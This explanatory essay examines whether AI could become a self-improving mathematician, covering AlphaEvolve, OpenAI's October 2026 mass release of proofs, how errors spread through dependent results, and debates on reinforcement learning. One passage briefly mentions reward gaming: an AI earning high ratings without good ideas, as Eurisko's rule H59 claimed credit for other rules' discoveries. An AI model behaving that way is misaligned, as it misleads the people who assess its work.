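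Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that a self-improving AI mathematician is feasible. In a talk there, *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, he considers whether AI can surpass the experts whose work it trained on by generating its own data, learning by reinforcement and checking its reasoning formally. He describes "cognitive wells", ways of reasoning that small changes cannot improve even though a very different approach would work better, and reports that AI systems can sometimes escape them. His examples are Goedel-Prover's successor and a method of running models that achieved the best score at the time on a hard olympiad test, for $20 to $30 a problem. Arora also acknowledges important hurdles. A better way of running a model improves its answers, but self-improvement also requires using those answers to train a better model.

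The loop would compound if each round's gains made the next round's at least as large, but none of these runs shows that. Minimo's gains shrank within five rounds. AlphaProof's success rate rose throughout training, but it was working through versions of the same million source problems, and fewer and fewer remained undecided. The Self-play Theorem Prover shows that posing new problems can postpone a plateau, but not that it can make progress speed up.

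### Measuring the worth of a definition

Lean accepts any well-formed definition, including AM's "even primes". A system that can add to its library therefore needs some other reason to keep "primes" and drop "even primes".

AlphaProof's reward for short proofs favours lemmas that shorten the current proof. But a definition may make one proof slightly longer and a hundred later proofs much shorter. AlphaProof works with a fixed library, so it isn't rewarded for shortening those later proofs. Hubert and colleagues say that research mathematics will require adding new concepts to the library, and that giving AI mathematical taste is an open problem.

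A search for proofs can still produce useful ideas. Castelvecchi describes how Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1966 about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Specialists had begun by restating the problem in terms of probability, but ChatGPT worked with the original wording. Tao says that its solution implicitly revealed a link between numbers and probability, though a person had to recognise the link's value.

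Barkeshli and colleagues explain why a prover needs new concepts and can't rely on more search alone. In their simplified model, search time grows exponentially with the length of the shortest proof. If each extra step doubles the time, a thousand times more computing power lets the prover find proofs only about ten steps longer. A better-trained prover wastes less time on bad steps, so search time grows more slowly with proof length, while a good definition shortens the proof itself.

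They discuss several ways a machine might score its own ideas.

A theorem's **efficiency** is the length of its shortest proof divided by the length of its statement. A 20-symbol theorem whose shortest proof has 10,000 symbols scores 500. This favours results that are quick to quote and save a lot of work. No program can find the shortest proof in every case, so a machine would have to use the shortest it could find with its current knowledge. The measure also gives a high score to some dull facts, such as the value of the billionth digit of π, which takes few symbols to state but a great deal of work to prove.

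Compression measures how much shorter a library becomes when it is rewritten using a new definition, after counting the length of the definition itself. If a 50-symbol expression occurs 200 times, defining it in 60 symbols and replacing each occurrence with one symbol reduces 10,000 symbols to 260. Programs that write code already use this method to choose new functions. It suits the layered definitions that Aksenov and colleagues found in Mathlib, but it may undervalue a definition that opens a new field, because there is little text yet for it to shorten.

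A prover could favour results that many others depend on, or that link distant parts of mathematics, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did. Many of these connections appear only after people have worked with a result for years.

New definitions could be judged by their usefulness for a standing task. For example, designers could give a system an endless supply of random equations to solve in whole numbers, or to prove unsolvable, and reward it for improving. A definition would then be valuable if it helped the system improve. But people would still have to choose the task, and the system would get no reward for developing a field that didn't help with equations.

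The program Fermat, from *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), can introduce a conjecture, introduce a definition or search for a proof, and a measure of interest guides its choice. Fermat develops this measure through an evolutionary search, whereas Lenat wrote AM's by hand. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, Fermat is rewarded for reproducing a given set of goals. It therefore learns to recognise the kind of concept its developers already wanted, and its success so far is in elementary topics such as arithmetic. Its measure is better founded than AM's, but its results are not yet evidence that a machine can recognise a valuable concept that no person has thought of.

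Barkeshli and colleagues also list ten criteria for a system that makes discoveries by itself. Among other things, it must propose definitions, select a few of its results as discoveries and explain why it chose them. Their "acid test" is whether the system keeps making new and interesting discoveries for as long as it runs. As of April 2026, they knew of no system that had passed. They asked three AI models to rate existing systems, and all three judged that Fermat produces new definitions and Minimo does not. These systems give no evidence that the loop in which new concepts lead to more theorems has run for long without people, or that it has accelerated.

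### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training AI

Success is much simpler to measure in the loop where new mathematics makes AI cheaper to train, because developers can time a program. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses such measurements. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. Language models propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores each new version, and AlphaEvolve keeps the best versions to modify further. It also preserves some variety so the search does not settle too early on one approach.

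Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the system had sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones, which made one component of the training software 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the component took up about 5 per cent of the training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing worldwide, and it sped up FlashAttention, a routine used in many language models, by up to 32.5 per cent.

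The Gemini saving came from dividing up the work better, which is closer to engineering than to new mathematics. AlphaEvolve's more mathematical discovery was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous record for this case, set in 1969, was 49, from applying Strassen's method twice. In tests on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer for about 75 per cent and improved on it for 20 per cent. One improvement was an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, which has no obvious use in training a model.

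A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported larger savings, though not for Gemini. The payments company Klarna had reportedly doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger had sped up the training and running of its molecular models about fourfold. Google's engineers had probably left less room for improvement in Gemini. These savings also don't make AlphaEvolve's own models cheaper to train. Google Cloud still cites the original 23, 1 and 0.7 per cent when it advertises the system. However, Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to help design its next AI chips, and one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs has gone into them. That could help later versions of Gemini, but Google DeepMind did not say by how much.

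People still do a lot of the work. Google DeepMind set up most of its experiments on open problems within hours, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months working out which goals and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The system improves whatever the evaluator measures, so a badly chosen score can make it optimize the wrong thing.

The published Gemini saving was a single 1 per cent cut in training time, and repeating it would not amount to an explosion. At 1 per cent a round, halving training time would take 69 rounds. Progress would accelerate only if each saving made the next one easier to find, and a 1 per cent cut in training time allows only about 1 per cent more experiments. The savings in engineers' time are much larger. AlphaEvolve reduced weeks of expert work on training software to days of automated experiments, and in two days it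 found rules for managing computer memory that had taken people months to find. If engineers' time holds back AI development more than computing does, these savings could speed up the loop far more than the 1 per cent cut in training time.

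## OpenAI's release of 372 results in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics, all written by an unreleased model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. The release is the largest test so far of whether AI produces mathematics faster than people can read it. It also gives some evidence on whether that mathematics builds on itself, because a few of the papers depend on others in the release.

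### What OpenAI published

OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. By 21 September it had solved more than 100 long-standing problems and the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that most of the published results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

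Most of the figures below come from Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, which appeared four days after the release.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems posed | About 4,000 |
| Problems with a published result | 372 (9% of those posed) |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372, or about 234 |
| Solved in special cases | 27% of the 372, or about 100 |
| Results that are counterexamples | 78 |
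| Papers | 722, then 719 after withdrawals |
| Papers with the main result checked in Lean | 300 (42%) |
| Withdrawn by 10 October | 3 |
| Repaired by 10 October | 14 |

Counts of the release vary a little. The 42 per cent is a share of papers, which Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives as 300 main results from 719 manuscripts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share with formal proofs at about a third, perhaps because it counted problems instead. Some later counts of the problems are slightly higher, such as 377. One possible reason is OpenAI's numbering, which had reached 376 by 7 October but appears to skip some numbers, including 123 and 163. OpenAI also kept adding to the collection, and on 23 November it posted a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

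The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million. For comparison, a mathematician might spend months on one of the longer papers.

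Three withdrawals and 14 repairs are few for 722 papers, and Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. But these errors came to light in four days, when people had read very little of the release, so they are weak evidence of how many errors remain in the papers that Lean has not checked.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot formulated this conjecture in 2001, in his third year of graduate school, according to Communications of the ACM's *Out of Bounds*. It concerns a colouring puzzle. Each point in a network gets one of a fixed number of colours, and each link has a rule that pairs the colours off, so the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. For example, if one end is red, the other must be blue, and if one end is green, the other must be yellow.

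If some colouring obeys every rule, a computer can find it quickly by picking a colour for one point, following the rules outwards, and trying a different colour for that point if they clash. This method fails when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which some colouring obeys nearly all the rules from one in which every colouring breaks nearly all of them. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, and most computer scientists believe no such methods exist.

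*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, covers part of the release and gives the exact theorem. The theorem allows any two error rates between 0 and 1/2. If both are 1 per cent, the proof gives a fast procedure that turns any case of 3SAT, a standard NP-hard logic problem, into a colouring puzzle with a fixed number of colours.

- If the logic problem has a solution, some colouring obeys at least 99 per cent of the rules. This property is called completeness.
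- If it has no solution, no colouring obeys more than 1 per cent. This is called soundness.

Anyone who could quickly tell the two kinds of puzzle apart could therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

The conjecture attracted so much work because it determines how well fast algorithms can approximate other problems. One such problem, Max-Cut, is to split the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. A fast algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, improving on that algorithm's guarantee is NP-hard.

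Proofs of this kind usually replace each variable of the logic problem with a block of points whose colours together encode the variable's value. Each rule can compare only two points, so the code must ensure that a false encoding breaks many rules. Earlier attempts used either the long code or the Hadamard code, but neither was enough. The long code records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the value, while the Hadamard code records only the answers to questions of a certain algebraic form.

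Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, read OpenAI's paper on the night of the release. Her husband, Aaronson, published some of her messages. She wrote that the proof used a completely new code with "some crazy recursive construction", meaning that the proof builds the code by repeatedly applying a step to its own output. She found the paper unclear and many of its citations irrelevant. It used earlier work with no explanation of why known impossibility results did not rule out that use. She wrote that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one component was supposed to guarantee, it combined claims from all over the paper into an answer.

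She struggled for at least two reasons. The code was new to her, and the paper was badly written, which made even its familiar parts hard to follow. Better writing can fix the second problem without anyone learning more mathematics. Gasarch (2026) reports in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the proof and got one. Gasarch wondered why OpenAI had not done the same.

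By 10 November Moshkovitz understood the proof well enough to give a three-hour talk on it. Aaronson (2026) writes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* that she explained where attempts with older codes had got stuck and how the proof's main new idea, a code based on trees, gets around their limitations. She did not get to the soundness analysis, which shows that an unsolvable logic problem never turns into a nearly solvable puzzle. Other experts were writing their own versions of the proof, but five weeks after the release nobody had finished a full human account.

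### A strip without zeros

The zeta function takes a point on a plane and returns another point, and a zero is a point where it returns 0. Apart from one well-understood set, all its zeros lie in a vertical strip between horizontal positions 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these zeros all lie on the strip's centre line, at 1/2.

Each zero adds a wave to the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x, and zeros further to the right add larger waves. The wave from a zero at horizontal position 7/8 grows roughly like x<sup>7/8</sup>, compared with x<sup>1/2</sup> for a zero on the centre line.

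OpenAI's 199-page paper proves that no zero lies to the right of 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so none lies to the left of 1/8 either, and the proof rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Before this, mathematicians could exclude only a sliver along each edge that narrowed further up the strip. For primes below 10<sup>80</sup>, the new result limits the error to roughly 10<sup>70</sup>, while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10<sup>40</sup>. The proof also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

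In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered this result "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving it without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The result is unusually easy to trust. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so a reader can quickly confirm that it matches the original problem. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements across the release matched the original problems.

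On 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) also reported that human experts had unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs. One likely reason is that many of its parts were familiar. The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers with particular divisors, but it describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* traces some of the techniques to mathematicians including Alexander Dunn. Experts who already knew these methods had much less to learn than Moshkovitz did from the Unique Games paper.

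### Equations with fractional solutions

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method that would decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. By 1970 mathematicians had proved that no such method exists. OpenAI's paper proves the same for solutions in fractions (rational numbers).

The two questions can have different answers for the same equation. For instance, 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers. The equation y<sup>2</sup> = x<sup>3</sup> − 2 has a whole-number solution, x = 3 and y = 5, and a fractional one, x = 1.29 and y = 0.383. Because fractions allow more solutions, a method might have existed for them even though none exists for whole numbers.

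Mathematicians had hoped to extend the 1970 result to fractions by finding an equation in x and some extra unknowns that has a solution in fractions exactly when x is a whole number. They could then have turned any question about whole-number solutions into one about fractional solutions. A method for fractions would therefore also work for whole numbers, which the 1970 result rules out. But nobody could find such an equation.

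OpenAI's 62-page proof doesn't need one. It relies instead on two other new results in the release. The first concerns elliptic curves, a family of equations that includes y<sup>2</sup> = x<sup>3</sup> − 2. The second proves a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, which links symmetries among the solutions of equations to special functions called modular forms. When Leech and colleagues wrote about the proof, nobody had confirmed either result.

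### How an error would spread

These papers are a small example of machine-made mathematics that depends on other machine-made mathematics. A reader who wants to check the whole proof about fractions has to check the other two papers first. Four other papers in the release also cite the zeta result. The table shows what would happen in each case if the earlier work were wrong.

| Later result | Earlier work it uses | Effect of an error in the earlier work |
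|---|---|---|
| No method for equations in fractions | Two new number-theory papers in the release | The proof fails until someone repairs the error or finds a way around it |
| Four papers that cite the zeta result | The strip without zeros | Any that need the strip would lose support, but a later theorem now also provides it |
| Two papers withdrawn on 7 October | A construction in a third paper | OpenAI withdrew all three |
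| Limits on approximating Max-Cut | Established results from before the release | An error in the Unique Games proof would have no effect |

The withdrawals show that such errors happen. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI found a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and the construction used in two others. The proofs in those two papers no longer worked, but their conclusions could still be true.

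With more layers, such errors would matter more. If each new paper has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others, a result that relies on two earlier papers as well as its own argument has about an 86 per cent chance of being sound. For the last paper in a chain of 36, the chance is about 16 per cent. Formal proof prevents this decline if Lean checks every paper in the chain and every formal statement matches the claim it represents. A chain that is only partly formalised still depends on the unchecked papers.

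Besides the Unique Games proof, OpenAI's release contains separate, direct proofs of the main limits on approximation that the conjecture was known to imply, including the limit for Max-Cut. These proofs start from results that complexity theorists had already established, so someone who only wants the Max-Cut limit can skip the unfamiliar code.

The chains in these examples are only two layers deep. Most of the work for readers comes from the breadth of the release, which they can divide by field. Number theorists can read the zeta paper while complexity theorists read the Unique Games paper. The backlog is large, but it is far from taking more than a lifetime to learn.

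### What readers have done since

Many mathematicians expected to need years to absorb the release. More than three dozen mathematicians described the release to The Verge with words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal", according to Signal Desk's summary of the report. Gasarch wrote on 18 October that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard to read even for experts. But he predicted that people would eventually understand the proofs, repair them where necessary and write enlightening versions.

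OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI, but it has published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 results. For the other 362, readers have to work out from the finished papers why the model tried a particular approach.

Lean does not necessarily help them do so. Gasarch cites Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, who argue that a Lean formalisation did not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. The theorem is still proved if its formal statement is faithful. But someone who reads the written proof may be studying an argument that Lean never checked, and may find a gap that is not in the formal proof.

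Machines have also improved on some of the results while people were still reading them. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's proof, which came 45 days after the release, covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis. It puts all the zeros on the centre line, whereas OpenAI's result had allowed them to be up to 3/8 away. Papers that only need the strip to contain no zeros can now cite the stronger theorem, but those that reuse the method of the October proof still depend on that proof.

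Something similar happened to a result about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The related determinant is much easier to compute, so mathematicians ask how large a table they need to express a permanent as a determinant. One of the October papers proved that for an n-by-n permanent the required size grows at least as fast as n<sup>3</sup>, up from the previous best bound of n<sup>2</sup>. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November imply that it grows faster than any fixed power of n. People who only want the best known bound no longer need to read the October paper, though its method may still be worth learning.

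A stronger theorem can make an earlier one unnecessary to read, so the number of published results overstates the backlog people have to learn. But the replacement may be harder to read, as Alpöge's Lean proof is.

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried before the release to publish a milestone of their own as rumours of an AI proof spread. Other researchers have begun to extend the AI's results. Leech and colleagues mention that a follow-up to the zeta result had already appeared.

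### Faster matrix multiplication

One of the results is a new method for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computation in AI training. The method multiplies two n-by-n matrices in a number of steps that grows like n<sup>9/4</sup>, or n<sup>2.25</sup>. The schoolbook method grows like n<sup>3</sup>, Strassen's like n<sup>2.81</sup> and the previous record like n<sup>2.37</sup>. For very large matrices, doubling the size multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. Aaronson noted that the new method takes a completely different approach from the one that held the previous record.

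The discovery may not make the AI's successors cheaper to train, because the growth rate leaves out a method's fixed overhead. The previous record-holding methods have so much overhead that they would save time only on matrices far larger than anyone uses. On 9 October Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results. He expected mathematicians who understood the ideas in all of them to find new uses, some practical. He added that the alternative was to leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

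### Is any of it a new field?

Nothing in these accounts of the release amounts to a new field. OpenAI gave the model existing problems to solve, so the release could not show whether the model would come up with good questions of its own. One paper, for example, proves that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that points exactly one unit apart always have different colours. That was a striking advance, but on a question that dates from 1950.

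The solutions contain new concepts and unexpected uses of old ones. Roman Sauer, another contributor to the reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his favourite techniques in two of them. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from the study of dynamical systems. Sauer and Sabine Braun had used it in a paper on curvature, and the model applied it to two problems that he said "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". Connecting distant areas is valuable, but it differs from inventing the technique, and mathematicians disagree about how much original thought making such connections takes.

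The tree-based code is the best candidate for theory-building in the release. It is a new definition, a leading specialist found it alien, and it succeeded where two well-studied codes had failed. But so far it is only a tool for answering Khot's question. For it to become the basis of a field, people or machines would need to find questions about it worth pursuing for their own sake, or use it on problems beyond the one the model built it for. Complexity theorists have used the long code in this second way since the 1990s, to prove limits on approximation for many different problems.

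## Does AI level off at what humans collectively know?

AI has already proved theorems that no person knew to be true, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved, and the other new theorems in the October release. The plateau view is therefore wrong if taken literally. A more careful version of the view is that AI's methods and concepts will level off. AI could then prove any number of new theorems, but only by combining ideas that people have already had.

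There are four main arguments for this version:

- A model that imitates people cannot do better than the people it imitates.
- Reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce reasoning it could already produce.
- Developers cannot reward theory-building, because nobody can check its value quickly.
- AI is using up a limited stock of results that known techniques can reach.

### Learning chess from weak players

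A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text that people wrote. If it did this perfectly, it would presumably make mistakes as often as they do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model trained to imitate people can still outperform them. It used chess because ratings measure a player's skill.

Researchers trained small language models on written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The models received only the moves and the result, not the board or the rules. The researchers trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model played 300 games against a chess program. The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500. The 1500 model did no better than the best players in its training data.

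The improvement came from how the models picked their moves. A model gives every possible move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it uses those probabilities to choose. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with the probability it gave that move. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

Suppose 40 out of 100 weak players would find the best move in a position, and the other 60 would make ten different mistakes, six players each. A model that copies them at a temperature of 1 finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature near 0, it finds the best move every time, because no mistake is as common. A low temperature therefore works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their simplified setting, a model can't beat its best source without a low temperature.

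A vote helps only if people make different mistakes, since an idea that everyone overlooks gets no votes. Zhang and colleagues measured less variety in the games that the 1500 model learned from, and they think this is why the model didn't improve.

So a model can surpass the people it imitates, but in this experiment the gain stopped at about 1500, well short of a strong human player. Zhang and colleagues say they found a way to remove errors but no evidence that a model can produce solutions that a human expert could not. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two more ways for an imitator to surpass the experts. It can rely on each expert in that expert's speciality, and it can combine what several experts know. The paper does not cover the discovery of skills that none of the experts had.

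Combining what experts know can be enough to settle a famous question. Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the accepted conjecture with tools from algebraic number theory. In their August 2026 essay *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi argue that an algebraic number theorist who set out to find a counterexample would probably have succeeded. But nobody with that background had a reason to work on the problem.

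### What reinforcement learning adds

Developers train AI with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Reinforcement learning can take a system past human ability, as it did when AlphaZero became far better at chess than any person. It is less clear whether this training does the same for language models.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They call the earlier version the base model. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Here is an invented example with ten problems:

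| Model | Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% on all ten problems | 5% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% on six problems, 0% on four | 54% | 60% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems given someone willing to sort through a hundred attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models across mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the practice problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell steadily. On a 2024 competition, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that its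 trained version could.

To check whether the base models were guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind a base model's correct answers to 25 problems it rarely got right. For 24 of those problems, at least one attempt contained a valid solution.

Distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, was the one method found to reliably extend what a model could solve. It raised the success rate however many attempts the model was given. It doesn't help whoever has the strongest model, because they have no better one to copy.

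Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have since questioned what a falling pass@256 means, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Reinforcement learning often uses eight attempts at each problem, and they point out that if even one is correct, 256 attempts are almost certain to include a success. More training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's attempts more alike, which can leave the model unable to solve other problems. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 rounds of training raised pass@1 only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

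During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, though, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, because training compares each attempt with the group's average. Chen and colleagues' model did learn from such groups, presumably because its training penalised wrong answers directly. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) supplied a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, then ran reinforcement learning, and repeated this three times. Average pass@256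 rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Because the solutions came from a teacher, this is partly distillation. AlphaProof practises on easier variants of a problem, which serves a similar purpose without a teacher.

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model abilities that its base model lacks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (July 2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues that ordinary reinforcement learning can only reweight what the base model already contains. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (February 2026), calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that training sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability.

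In research mathematics, the difference between sharpening and discovery is smaller than it sounds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 70 per cent of the time completes a 100-step proof about three times in 10<sup>16</sup> attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now find in a few attempts a proof it had almost no chance of completing before. Yue and colleagues mostly used problems with much shorter solutions, where a few hundred attempts can make up for unreliable steps.

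Even if Yue and colleagues are right about larger models, the limit they describe is the base model's ability, which is different from human knowledge. Suppose a base model would have written the Unique Games proof once in a trillion attempts, and reinforcement learning made that proof likely. By their definition, the training would have added no new ability, but the proof would still be mathematics that no person knew.

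### Riemann's lecture

The argument about rewards is harder to answer. Jeremy Avigad, who works on logic and formal proof, set it out in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), posted on Tao's blog on 5 October, the day before OpenAI's release. He observes that reinforcement learning credits a move only if the whole attempt succeeds. He thinks this "breeds superhuman cleverness" but may miss creativity and strategy.

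His example comes from the mathematician Matthew Ballard. In 1853 Bernhard Riemann had to give a lecture to qualify for a teaching post at Göttingen, and he offered Carl Friedrich Gauss three topics. Gauss reportedly chose the one Riemann was least prepared for. The lecture introduced the general idea of a manifold, a space that looks flat up close but may curve on a larger scale, as the surface of the Earth does. It also separated how a space is connected from how one measures distances in it.

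Riemann was not solving an open problem in his lecture, which appeared in print only in 1868, after his death. Einstein built general relativity on Riemann's geometry nearly half a century later, and mathematicians didn't define manifolds rigorously until the twentieth century. Today engineers use Riemann's ideas in robotics and medical imaging. Ballard argues that no reinforcement-learning system could have scored Riemann's choices, because the benefits came too late and in too many places.

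Tao makes a similar argument in Patel's podcast episode *Terence Tao*. He says that an idea's worth depends partly on what other people later do with it. Copernicus's model of the planets was simpler than Ptolemy's but at first less accurate, so a reward for accuracy would have favoured the wrong theory. Tao concludes that judging ideas "may never be something that you can just reinforcement learn".

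This argument may prove too much, because it would apply to people as well. Riemann was never rewarded for the later use of his geometry in general relativity. He developed his judgement from the mathematics he read, the problems he worked on and the people he talked to, all of which gave him feedback within days or years. If people can learn taste from quick feedback and then use it on questions that take much longer to settle, perhaps machines can too.

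The wait was also shorter than the example suggests. Avigad quotes Felix Klein, who was a young mathematician when the lecture was published and remembered its "extraordinary impact" on his generation. They found much of it obscure but could tell that it was deep. A developer could train a model to predict such reactions and use its predictions to reward an AI that does mathematics. The reward would take seconds instead of decades, but the AI might learn to get high ratings without having good ideas, much as Eurisko's rule H59 got one by taking credit for other rules' discoveries.

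The missing reward is a good reason to expect AI to improve more slowly at theory-building than at proving theorems, but a weaker reason to expect that its theory-building will never improve.

### Is the stock of reachable results running out?

Avigad, again crediting Ballard, wrote that AI's solutions to open problems had all come from "cobbling together available techniques". A clear example is the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which a public OpenAI model found in about an hour in July 2026. The conjecture says that if a network stays connected when any one link is removed, one can choose loops in it that together use every link exactly twice. In the network formed by a cube's corners and edges, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, because every edge borders two faces. The proof is two pages long and, according to Spencer in *AI solves 50 year old maths problem …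 in one hour!*, uses only knowledge that people have had since the 1980s.

If AI only combines techniques, it may eventually run out of useful combinations. Tao raises a related worry about open problems in a passage that Willison (2026) posted on 9 September, writing that people are now mining good problems "in a non-renewable fashion". Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can attract enough AI effort to finish it before the original project has fully developed. Researchers might respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

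Tao is concerned with the health of mathematics, and he doesn't conclude that AI will level off. But his picture suggests that many of the results in 2026 may have been within reach for some time before anyone asked for them. thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that after OpenAI announced its Astra model had solved ten problems, Levent Alpöge gave the same problems to Anthropic's Fable. Fable was already available, and it solved five of them within a day. A backlog of neglected problems can yield unusually many results in one year even if models stop improving, and then run low.

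If AI were levelling off at what humans collectively know, each new model should fail on much the same problems as the one before. So far, newer models have solved some problems that earlier ones could not. The computer scientist Henry Yuen made little progress on one of his favourite problems with GPT-5.5 in July, and Astra solved it a few weeks later. OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success, including some of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. AI had solved two of those by the end of November. The October model failed on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it, and trying those problems again with later models would be a better test of whether AI is levelling off than counting successes.

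The number of combinations also grows when somebody invents a technique. If mathematicians have 1,000 techniques, one more creates 1,000 new pairs to try, though most will be useless. The argument that AI will run out of combinations therefore depends on the argument about rewards, because machines that can invent good techniques will keep creating new combinations.

### What people said in August, and what happened next

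After OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appeared on 1 August 2026, several people tried to say what AI still couldn't do.

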